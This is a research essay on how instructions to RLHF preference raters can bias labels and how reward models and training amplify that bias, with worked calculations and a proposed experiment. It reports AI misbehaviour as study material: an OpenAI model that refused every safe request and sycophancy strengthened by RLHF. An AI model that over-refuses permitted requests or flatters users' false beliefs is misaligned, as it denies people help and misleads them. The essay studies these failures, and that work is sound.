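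Tutors probably learn more from the worked examples than from any single sentence in the guidelines. xAI labels some sample answers "a shining example of what Grok should be" and others "a violation of our principles". One of the violations is an answer about a "diversity quota" at Disney that said a quota "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation". Another answers a question about racism against white people by describing the impact of racism on marginalised groups. A tutor who studied several of these verdicts could predict the likely verdict on the next answer, even though xAI also says that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily prioritise right-wing beliefs. Another worker, who had experience elsewhere in the industry, called the political focus "very normal work".

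The Apple case shows how raters could draw conclusions from a change in the rules. Politico reported that the March 2025 version of the guidelines dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", made vaccines and elections sensitive topics, and mentioned Donald Trump more often. Each of these changes the rating criteria. A rater who saw them two months after Trump returned to office might also guess what Apple was worried about, and apply that guess to responses the rules don't cover. Apple and its contractor Transperfect both deny any shift in approach, and Transperfect says it handled more than 70 routine guideline updates over the past year.

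That is more than one update a week. A worker on Google's AI products similarly complained that guidelines changed too rapidly to enforce consistently, according to an extract from the *Guardian* in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. Raters who can't keep up with the rules may find it easier to remember what the company seems to want.

The developer may not know what its raters have read. Surge drew up a list of approved and banned websites for work on Anthropic's Claude. Approved sources included Harvard University, and banned ones included Reddit. Anthropic said it was unaware of the list until reporters asked, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. A project manager at a contractor could similarly add a hint about which response is expected to win without anyone at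 the AI company approving it.

None of the passages in the table tells raters that a particular model usually wins. The passages are a poor sample, since reporters quote what is striking and most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the wording may never have affected a reward model. According to Android Authority, Google says its raters' scores don't directly change its algorithms and mainly help measure how well its systems work.

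### OpenAI's model that refused every safe request

Instructions can also produce unwanted labels because of what they leave out. The clearest company account of this is OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a chatbot that refused dangerous requests but answered harmless ones that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Their annotators had been labelling similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, an annotator sampled four responses from a model and rated them from 1 to 7. When the right response was a refusal, a perfect refusal scored 7, a long-winded or otherwise flawed one scored lower, and a response with forbidden content scored 1.

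After the first training run, the model refused every safe request in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score, because a chatbot that refuses everything never produces anything harmful.

The researchers traced the problem to their own instructions. They had asked annotators to collect diverse responses but hadn't said how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal for the annotator to mark down, and only a third did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals with good ratings as refusals with bad ones, and the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again. In human evaluations, the retrained model still refused about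 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for a model trained with the researchers' new method, in which a language model checks each response against written rules.

In another OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranking responses to people who had mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues say that annotators may have to rely on personal biases when instructions are underspecified.

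Nobody in this account told annotators what result to expect, so it isn't evidence of an expectancy effect. In the refusal case, every rating could have been correct, and the problem was which responses the annotators saw. The hotline case is more relevant, because people filled a gap in the instructions with an assumption. If a guideline had included a remark about which response usually wins, some of them might have used that instead.

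### How enforcement adds to the wording

An instruction matters more when someone checks whether raters follow it. Projects check this by using gold pairs, which have known answers, and by scoring how often a rater agrees with the researchers or with other raters. Consequences for raters range from a bonus to removal.

Suppose the painkiller pair is one of 20 gold pairs, and a rater has to match the researchers' answers on at least 16 to stay on the project. The rater prefers A. If they judged every pair on its merits, they would match the researchers 75% of the time and have about a 41% chance of reaching 16. But they have read in the guideline that the careful model usually wins. If choosing the careful response on the close pairs, including this one, raises their match rate to 85%, their chance of staying rises to about 83%, and a few of their labels record preferences they don't hold.

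This works only if the answer key favors the same responses as the hint. If pharmacists wrote the key without seeing the hint, and careful responses won only half of the close pairs, a rater who always chose the careful one would gain nothing and might lose the job. Gold pairs would then protect the labels from the hint's influence. The risk of distortion is greatest when the people who expect the new model to win also write the key.

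Scores for agreement with other raters don't offer this protection, because there is no answer key. If three raters all think A is slightly better, but all have read the same hint favoring B and expect the other two to follow it, each scores best by choosing B. They agree perfectly and get the top score, but the developer learns nothing about the two responses.

Companies can also select raters who will give the labels the company wants without an incentive. One xAI worker told Business Insider that the training process for tutors seemed designed to filter out those with more left-leaning beliefs. If that is right, the remaining tutors could apply the guidelines sincerely, and their labels would lean the same way as if they had been guessing what the company wanted.

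Scale AI reportedly offered contractors a bonus for a particular result, which is the most direct kind of incentive. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* summarises documents reviewed by Business Insider about contractors who compared Bard's answers with thousands from ChatGPT. They were supposed to make Bard better than GPT-4, and could earn 15% extra for responses that clearly beat ChatGPT's. Scale denies using ChatGPT's answers to train any model, and calls the work standard side-by-side evaluation.

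Paying people to write a better answer is reasonable, but everyone on the project could also tell from the offer which side was supposed to win. A contractor who both improved Bard's answers and judged them would have had a financial interest in the result, though Windows Central doesn't report who did the judging. The student collectors of 1963 stood to gain far more relative to their pay, since their bonus would have doubled it. But their bonus depended on someone else's ratings, while a rater with a similar bonus could earn it just by clicking on the expected answer.

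### The case for shifting the labels

Whether following guidelines counts as distortion depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes. In descriptive annotation, people report their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one view that the guidelines spell out, whether or not they share it.

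The researchers showed how different the results can be by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
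| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about "criteria" made no difference by itself. People who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave personal opinions, and both groups tended to disagree among themselves about the same posts. Raters applied a common standard only when they had detailed guidelines.

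In the painkiller example, a descriptive project might ask raters, "Which answer would you rather receive?" If a guideline praising warnings reduced the number choosing A from 60 raters in 100 to 45, the survey results would misrepresent what people want. A prescriptive project would ask which response better follows the company's policy on medicines, and give raters several pages about who needs a warning. The same fall would then be progress, and the developer would worry about the 45 who still chose A. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in a prescriptive project as a sign that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

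Rating work for the large developers often looks prescriptive. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a contractor's description of rating Google's AI products. She saw a prompt and two responses, chose the one that best fitted the guidelines, apparently without being asked which she liked, and then rated it for violations.

There is a strong argument for working this way, where an instruction fails if it leaves the labels unchanged. A developer has to decide how its chatbot will talk about medicines, and users will hold the developer responsible for the answer. Leaving the decision to whoever accepted the labelling job wouldn't make it neutral. The annotators who favoured a US hotline had no detailed instructions on that point, and their choice would have served users elsewhere badly. And if people often construct their preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues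 argue, there may be no settled preference for a guideline to distort. Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is to leave the matter unaddressed, because the resulting dataset neither surveys opinion nor applies a policy.

All of that supports criterion instructions. It gives much less support to telling raters that "our new model usually wins", because that sentence gives them no standard to apply. Unlike that prediction, a criterion can count against the new model. Suppose the new model answers the painkiller question with "Yes, take as much as you need." Raters with the criterion wording would mark this answer down because it contains no warning. For raters with the expectation wording, the hint would still favour the new model, provided they could tell which answer came from it.

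People can also challenge a criterion. Röttger and colleagues list this as a benefit of prescriptive guidelines, since people can read the belief that a dataset encodes and object to it. For example, a pharmacist could argue that Surge's ban on medical advice is too strict. A prediction that the new model will win states no belief about medicines for the pharmacist to dispute, and it may come true partly because the raters have read it.

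A prediction can sometimes tell raters what standard to apply if the task has a threshold, as scoring out of ten does. Moderators who hear that about one post in ten is hateful learn something about how bad a post must be before they should mark it, and Surge's remark about overthinking may have been meant to adjust the threshold. A choice between two responses has no threshold to adjust. If the developer in the running example meant the hint that the new model "gives more careful answers" as a request for caution, they could have asked for caution directly, and raters would have known that it was a request.

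### What is the rater there to do?

Coyne asks why a developer should consider a rater's judgment at all. He describes three possible roles, each with different implications for when a rater should follow instructions.

In the role Coyne calls extension, the rater stands in for designers who don't have time to judge every response. The right choice between A and B is the one the designers would make, and they can overrule a rater whenever they disagree, so a rater who follows the criterion wording is doing the job. Following a hint also looks most defensible in this role, since the hint is a clue to what the designers like. But the clue is weak, because the designers have guessed how the new model will do overall and haven't compared these two answers. A rater who relies on the hint gives the designers their own guess as if it were a new judgment. Coyne also points out that designers may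 want raters to track something outside the company, such as whether an answer would prevent harm, and in that case it makes more sense to choose raters for their knowledge than for their agreement with the designers.

A rater can also serve as a source of evidence. The developer should recruit pharmacists for evidence about a fact, such as whether B's list of people at risk is right, and a representative sample for evidence about what the community thinks. These judgments are valuable because they don't come from the developer. If 100 raters all rely on the same hint, their labels partly repeat one opinion, though they look like 100 separate ones. Criterion instructions can also make this evidence less useful. If a pharmacist thinks B's warning is excessive but has to prefer any answer with a warning, her label is no longer evidence about whether the warning is needed.

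In the third role, raters have authority. Their decision counts because of who they are, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and argues that its members would have to be a random or representative selection of the public. They might decide, for example, how cautious a chatbot should be about medicines. Even the criterion wording is then interference, because it settles the question the group was supposed to decide. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Choosing raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they stray all take away the independence that their authority depends on.

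Few real projects fit neatly into one role. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wanted raters to reflect the researchers' preferences, but it also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests that it wanted evidence as well. Coyne's larger worry is about how companies describe the results. A developer might say that it deferred to the judgment of experts or the public when it had steered the labels itself, and so appear less responsible for what its system does. An undisclosed hint to raters about which model is expected to win would make such a description even more misleading, because the developer could truthfully report that most raters preferred the new model without mentioning the hint.

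He proposes splitting the task. In the painkiller case, pharmacists could judge whether the warnings are accurate, a representative group could decide how much caution people should get, and staff trained on company policy could check whether the wording follows it. Criterion instructions about caution would belong only in the policy check, and a statement about which model usually wins wouldn't belong in any of the three.

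### How much do principles leave open?

Even long guidelines leave many decisions to raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "discretion". The researchers tried to measure it in two public sets of preference labels about safety, Anthropic's early harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which response in each pair followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

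This sorts the pairs into three kinds. The principles agree if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if some favour one response and some the other. They are indifferent if none favours either. In one of the researchers' examples, which is close to the painkiller question, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts.

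The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs, and in the rest they agreed or were indifferent. Where they agreed, the raters' label contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

That word is too strong for what they found. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers borrowed theirs, and workers can't be said to have disobeyed rules they were never given. Anthropic had largely left its workers to interpret harm for themselves. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response a principle favoured. When the researchers tested it as a rater, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but they were checking it against its own earlier verdicts. The 28.9% is better read as how often the raters disagreed with one AI system's reading of a plausible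 set of rules.

The sorting of pairs still suggests where a hint would be hardest to catch. When the principles agree, a rater who follows a hint against them leaves a label that an auditor can question. When the principles conflict or favor neither response, an auditor can't use them to question either label. A rater who picked B because the new model usually wins could cite the principle about experts, just as one who picked A could cite the principle about being helpful. Adding principles wouldn't necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues expect that more principles would leave fewer pairs without guidance but create more conflicts, and that narrower principles would do the reverse.

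## How would shifted labels distort a reward model?

A hint changes a comparison only if it changes how far apart the rater puts the two responses. In the painkiller example, A scored 1.5 and B scored 1.1, which gave A about 60% of the choices. If a remark in the guidelines that "our models have become very good" adds the same amount, c, to both scores, the chance of choosing A is still

sigmoid((1.5 + c) − (1.1 + c)) = sigmoid(0.4) ≈ 60%

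whatever the size of c. A change that raises or lowers every response equally is a uniform shift, and it cancels out of every pair. The collectors in the portrait experiments expected a high or low average across all the photographs, which is an expectation of this kind. Whatever one makes of Chow's null result, a general rise in optimism among preference raters would leave their choices between two responses as they were.

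Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if two reward models differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences, and ideal training against either one produces the same AI system. So raters could be equally generous to every answer about medicines and equally harsh on every poem without changing the system that ideal training produces. A chatbot can't choose its prompts, and a bonus given to every answer about medicines doesn't change how those answers rank against each other.

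### Where a shared lift still matters

This protection can fail when raters score responses one at a time. Suppose an early batch contains only the older model's answers, with neutral instructions, and a later batch contains only the new model's answers, with a note that quality has improved. Answer A gets 7 out of 10 in the first batch. Answer B, in the second, would have got 6.5 under neutral instructions, but the note raises its score to 7.5. The shift is uniform within each batch, yet a developer who pools the scores and builds pairs from them will record B as the winner. Putting both models' answers in every batch would stop the framing from favouring either model, although comparisons across batches would still contain some random error.

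A shift in raters' scores can also change pass-or-fail marks. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual statistical model for graded labels, in which each response has a hidden score and thresholds divide the range of scores into grades. With one threshold, the chance of a pass is sigmoid(score − threshold). Adding 0.4 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.4, so a response exactly at the original threshold passes 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the shift is the same for every rater, the responses keep their order, but a developer who trains only on responses that pass will include more borderline ones.

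Some comparisons also include an implicit threshold for acceptable quality. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared two anonymous chatbots and voted for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In the first round, 129 of the 1,291 accepted votes were "both are bad", and the researchers counted each as half a win for each chatbot. Suppose one chatbot led another 60:40, and a pessimistic introduction turned a fifth of each one's votes into "both are bad". The leader's share would fall to 58%. A uniform shift can therefore shrink a difference in this format, but it won't reverse one.

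### A shift that favours one kind of response

The hint in the running example, that the new model "gives more careful answers, and it usually wins", doesn't lift both responses equally. It produces a feature-linked shift, which favours responses with a particular property. If b is the extra lead that the hint gives the careful response, then

P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid(r(B) − r(A) + b)

The table shows what happens when b is 0.4.

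| Careful response's lead without the hint | Chosen without the hint | Chosen with the hint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 35.4% | 8.5 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 |

In the painkiller pair, A starts ahead by 0.4, so this hint would reduce that lead to zero and change a 60:40 split to an even one.

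Nobody has measured b for a sentence in a labelling guideline, but earlier results give a rough range. The weak hints in the economic games would move an even pair to about 55%, a b of 0.2. The false majority claims that Koo and colleagues showed to crowd workers moved choices to roughly 69%, a b of 0.8, though perhaps half of that shift came from merely naming one of the systems.

Studies of votes on chatbot answers provide comparable estimates for other features. In the second round of their study, Huang and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.39 in an answer's favour for each standard deviation by which it was relatively longer than its rival. Their first-round estimate was 0.17, which could be due to chance. The comparison site Arena.ai published a figure of 0.25 in 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government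 site. A one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, a shift of 0.17. This fell to 11%, or 0.10, when they also adjusted for length and language. Voters may have had good reasons to prefer longer or better-organised answers, so these figures don't measure bias, but they do suggest that a b of 0.4 would be at the upper end of the effects of such visible features.

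### How the shift gets into the reward model

A reward model is given the prompt and the responses but not the guideline, so if raters favour the new model's answers, training can only link their choices to something in the text. In the weighted-sum version that Liu and colleagues describe, the weight on a feature that is 1 for careful answers and 0 for others would rise by exactly b. If the new model's answers are also longer and contain more lists, some of that increase may go to length and lists instead, and the reward model will then give higher scores to long answers even when they aren't careful. Zilinskas and colleagues had the same difficulty in separating features, as their estimates for headers and lists each fell by about 60% once they included the other kinds of formatting.

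A hint distorts a reward model much less when it concerns something the text doesn't show. Suppose raters learn that the response on the left usually wins, and the project puts each response on the left half the time. With a b of 0.4, a response with a lead of 3 would win 96.8% of the time on the left and 93.1% on the right. The average is 94.9%, close to the 95.3% expected without the hint. Two evenly matched responses would still each win half the time on average.

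The small percentage changes on clear pairs in the table understate the effect on a reward model, which fits the logarithm of the odds. In those terms, going from 95.3% to 96.8% is the same step of 0.4 as going from 50% to 59.9%. Adding clear pairs to the dataset therefore doesn't reduce the bias, unless raters ignore the hint when one response is obviously better. They may well do so, and then a reward model with a single weight for caution would learn a value between 0 and 0.4.

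Collecting more labels doesn't help either. With 10,000 labels on pairs that raters would otherwise split evenly, about 5,990 would go to the careful response. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), about half a percentage point. With only 100 labels, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the developer might reasonably suspect that 60% was a fluke. The larger sample removes that doubt, but the share stays near 60%.

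Showing the hint to fewer raters reduces the distortion. If half the raters see it, the careful response wins about 55% of the evenly matched pairs (the average of 50% and 59.9%), and the learned reward gap is about 0.2.

### Why random errors do less harm

Preference labels contain many errors that have nothing to do with hints. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, two equally preferred responses still each win 50% of the time, because as many labels flip one way as the other. A response that would have won 95.3% of the time wins only 77.2% of the time, so the reward model underestimates its lead but still ranks it higher.

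Raters who are less sensitive to quality have a similar effect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates them by dividing every difference in quality by a "temperature". At a temperature of 2, accuracy on a pair that raters had labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. Enough labels can make up for this kind of error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their error-free versions. The mathematical trend that the researchers had found without errors still held, though the results fit it slightly less closely. They suspect that more labels are needed for the errors to average out.

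Afsharrad and colleagues randomly replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had recorded how much better one response was than another. They then trained a reward model and measured how often it picked the better response on the RewardBench benchmark. The score was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them replaced and 0.757 with half replaced. Guessing would score about 0.5.

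They also tested what they call "systematic shift" noise, which moved each affected label one step up or down the scale with equal probability. This hardly lowered the score, even when it affected every label. Despite the name, the shifts had no shared direction, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a hint pushed all the raters the same way.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, come closer to testing that. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's early preference data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped labels according to response length, so that shorter responses appeared to be better. They checked how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

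| Labels flipped | Correct after random flips | Correct after flips favouring short responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels in favour of short responses did more harm than flipping 40% at random. A variant of DPO designed for noisy labels coped when 10% of the labels were flipped by length, with 62.1% correct, but its accuracy fell to 49.2% at 20% and 44.9% at 40%, which is worse than guessing.

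The exact figures should be read with some caution, since the damage from length-based flips doesn't grow steadily with their number. The flips were also cruder than a hint would be, because a hint's effect depends on how close the pair is. A b of 0.4 changes about 10 labels in 100 on even pairs, but only one or two in 100 when the careful response is already clearly preferred. Still, the comparison shows that the share of wrong labels doesn't reliably predict how much harm they do.

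Data cleaning may not catch a shared bias either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 39.0% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 3.6% of those in HelpSteer, an earlier version of HelpSteer2. Such programs look for labels that don't fit the patterns in the rest of the data. If most raters follow the same hint, following it becomes one of those patterns, and an honest label against the careful response is more likely to be flagged.

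### Can working conditions bias many raters alike?

Raters may share a bias without having read the same hint. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that long exposure to stressful work could change what raters like, and suggest that strained raters may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance. A few contractors employ many of the raters, on similar schedules and with similar material, so the change could affect a large group at once.

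If a fraction f of the labels come from affected raters, and being affected raises the chance of choosing the reassuring response by δ, the share of labels favoring that response rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, raters who would have split evenly between two responses choose the reassuring one 53% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.12 higher than the other.

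This average shift is a separate problem from correlation between raters' judgments. Suppose 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to detect but doesn't make it larger. For a pair of responses that raters prefer equally often, a developer who treated the raters as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, when it is about 7.

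Testing the reward model on fresh labels won't reveal the bias if the same raters supply them. The test could even make the bias look like an improvement. On pairs that unbiased raters would split evenly, a reward model that has learned to favour careful answers would predict about 60% of the new labels correctly if the hint's b were 0.4, while a model without the bias could predict only 50%.

This is all a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from preference raters, and they chose their numbers as illustrations. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation between such raters. Their arithmetic applies more easily to a written hint, because a guideline gives every rater the same sentence and no assumption about stress is needed. It still requires a value for δ, which is also unknown.

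### How training enlarges a small gap

For an ideal version of the last training stage, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(r / t)

Here t is the strength of the penalty. The smaller t is, the further the system can move from the starting model to get a higher reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a careful answer or a plain one, and their scores differ only because of the hint. The table shows how often the trained system would give the careful answer.

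| Penalty t | All raters saw the hint (gap 0.4) | Half saw it (gap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 88% |

When t is 1, the system gives careful answers about as often as the biased raters chose them. When t is 0.1, a 60:40 split in the labels becomes 98:2 in the system's behaviour. Even the gap of 0.12 from the example about working conditions would produce a split of roughly 77:23.

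These figures assume that the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model reproduces their choices perfectly, that training reaches its theoretical optimum, and that there are only two answers to choose from. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. The effect of t also depends on the scale of the scores, so a t of 0.1 is not extreme in every system. DPO, which skips the reward model, gives the same result under these assumptions because it has the same optimum.

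Some developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score instead of retraining the system. Even a tiny difference in score can then determine which answer is kept. Suppose careful and plain answers are equally common and would score the same apart from a small advantage for careful ones. At least one of four answers will be careful 94% of the time, and a careful answer will then be chosen whether the advantage is 0.4 or 0.01. Other differences in the answers' scores would weaken this effect.

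In a study by Huang and colleagues, votes changed a system's behaviour. AI agents each trained a model from the same starting point. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. One agent's model increased its median answer length from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508. Its rating also improved greatly, even after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, so the longer answers may really have been better. Either way, the agent had only the votes to go by, and they don't include people's reasons.

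### When does training amplify raters' bias?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out the conditions more generally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). The paper is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, but much of the analysis applies to any property of a response, including caution.

Given a finished reward model, the formula above assigns each response a weight of exp(r / t). A property becomes more common exactly when the responses that have it carry a higher average weight than the rest. Comparing average scores is enough to predict this when training is light, but when training is heavy, a few responses with extremely high scores can dominate the average weight and reverse the result.

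The change also depends on how often the starting model shows the property. It is usually small if the model almost never or almost always does, but heavy training can make it large even then. With a gap of 0.4 and a t of 0.1, a model that initially gives careful answers 1% of the time would end up giving them 36% of the time, while one that starts at 0.01% would reach only about 0.5%.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to how raters choose between a response that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, p is the chance that a rater picks the agreeing response, and ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of that choice. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when these log-odds average above zero.

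A reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters pick the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds of picking agreement is about −0.11, so the reward model favours correction. The same calculation applies to careful and plain answers, where a hint adds b directly to the average. If b is 0.4, an average of −0.11 becomes 0.29, and training would push the system in the opposite direction.

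To see how common such gaps are, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the researchers generated more new responses per prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Training pressure therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model scores higher, and isn't harmful in itself.

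The experiment supports the link between the reward model and the system's behaviour. The researchers didn't measure the bias of the people whose labels trained those reward models, so the link between the raters and the reward model rests on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited data. The study also doesn't involve instructions. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief.

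### Why the damage may stay small

If the plain answer is better by 3 and the hint gives the careful answer a bonus of 0.4, the plain answer is still ahead by 2.6, and the trained system will still strongly favor it. The distortion mainly affects choices where raters saw little difference. If the two answers really are equally good, picking the careful one does the user little harm, but raters can miss differences that matter. An unnecessary warning that is harmless in one answer may also become tiresome when it appears in thousands of them.

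Most developers also combine labels from several sources. If only one contractor's raters see the hint and they supply 20% of the labels, the careful response wins about 52% of even pairs and the learned gap is 0.08. At a t of 0.1, that gap would still give a 69:31 split, but at a t of 1 it would be barely noticeable. The other labels dilute the effect only if they cover the same kinds of prompts. If the contractor labels all the questions about medicines, the other 80% of labels won't offset the shift on that subject.

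Later training can weaken or override the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that developers train in several stages, often with different raters, and may use more than one reward model. They may also add safety instructions afterwards. In the delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, the size of the shift in people's choices was a poor predictor of the learned reward's quality, so even a reliable estimate of b wouldn't be enough to determine the effect on the final system.

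A developer who knows which feature the hint favoured can try to subtract the bonus. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a system more sycophantic. In the simple example with two equally good answers, a penalty of this kind would take 0.4 off the score of every careful answer. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and it would require a reliable way to detect the feature. It would also block any increase in the feature, including one that raters would have wanted without the hint.

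Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted chatbot rankings for formatting, length and language. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking measured ability any better. Similarly, a developer who lowers the scores of all careful answers might correct for the hint, or might remove a warning that someone with a stomach ulcer needed.

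## How could a labelling project test for the effect and reduce it?

To correct for a hint in the instructions, a developer needs to know how much it changed the labels. An experiment missing from the existing research could measure this. Researchers would randomly give each rater one of four instructions for the same pairs of responses, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels.

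### Four instructions for the same pairs

Each pair would contain a plain answer and a careful one, like A and B in the painkiller example. A single model should write both, at similar length. Otherwise, a hint about caution could change how the reward model scores length, or some other habit of the newer model. Raters would see the answers in random positions, without model names.

| Group | Added to "Read both responses and choose the better one" |
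|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Plain expected | "In an earlier round, the more direct answer usually won." |
| Careful expected | "In an earlier round, the more careful answer usually won." |
| Criterion only | "A response is better if it warns the people who could come to harm." |

The hints describe the answers because raters who can't see the models' names wouldn't know what "version A usually wins" referred to. Both hints can be true if the researchers first run two small rounds, one on questions where warnings matter and one on questions where they are padding. De Quidt and colleagues avoided false statements by telling people what they expected of "participants who are shown these instructions", which was true in both groups because the instructions included the hint. That wording mostly tests whether people comply with the researchers' expectations. Reporting the results of an earlier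 round also gives raters a reason to believe one answer is better, as a remark about the new model's record would.

The criterion group shows whether raters respond to instructions at all. If the criterion shifts their choices by 15 percentage points and the hints have no effect, raters probably read the instructions but disregarded the hints. If neither has any effect, they may have skipped the text. At the end of the job, the researchers should also ask raters which answer they thought the developer expected to win, since people can notice an expectation without acting on it.

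The test would also vary how close the two answers in a pair are in quality and how raters are paid. Some pairs would be close, and others would have a clear winner, which would be the plain answer in half of the clear pairs and the careful answer in the rest. A pilot with neutral instructions and a panel of pharmacists could sort the pairs into close and clear. Within each group, half the raters would earn a flat fee. The others would earn a smaller fee plus a bonus for matching their group's majority, with the same average total. Comparing these halves would show whether paying for agreement strengthens the effect of a hint.

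The test should run for several weeks, because nobody knows whether the effect of a hint wears off. Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend comparing the first and second halves of each experimenter's results to look for changes in behaviour, and the same comparison would work for each rater's labels.

The researchers would then train the reward models from the same starting model, with the same settings and number of labels, and repeat the training several times to average out random variation. Each reward model would score the same new pairs. The main result would be the careful answers' average score minus the plain answers' average score. If a hint moves labellers from an even split to choosing the careful answer 55% of the time, this difference should be about 0.2 higher than for the neutral group's model.

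The labels for the common test set should come from new raters with neutral instructions, because a model would score higher for sharing the bias of raters who had read a hint. Any two reward models will also differ somewhat by chance. The researchers could estimate this variation by splitting the neutral group's raters in two, training a model on each half, and comparing the two models. The estimate would be slightly too high, because each half has fewer labels than the full group.

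### How many labels would it take?

Suppose the neutral group chooses the careful answer in 50% of close pairs, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The usual formula for the number of independent labels in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

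where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

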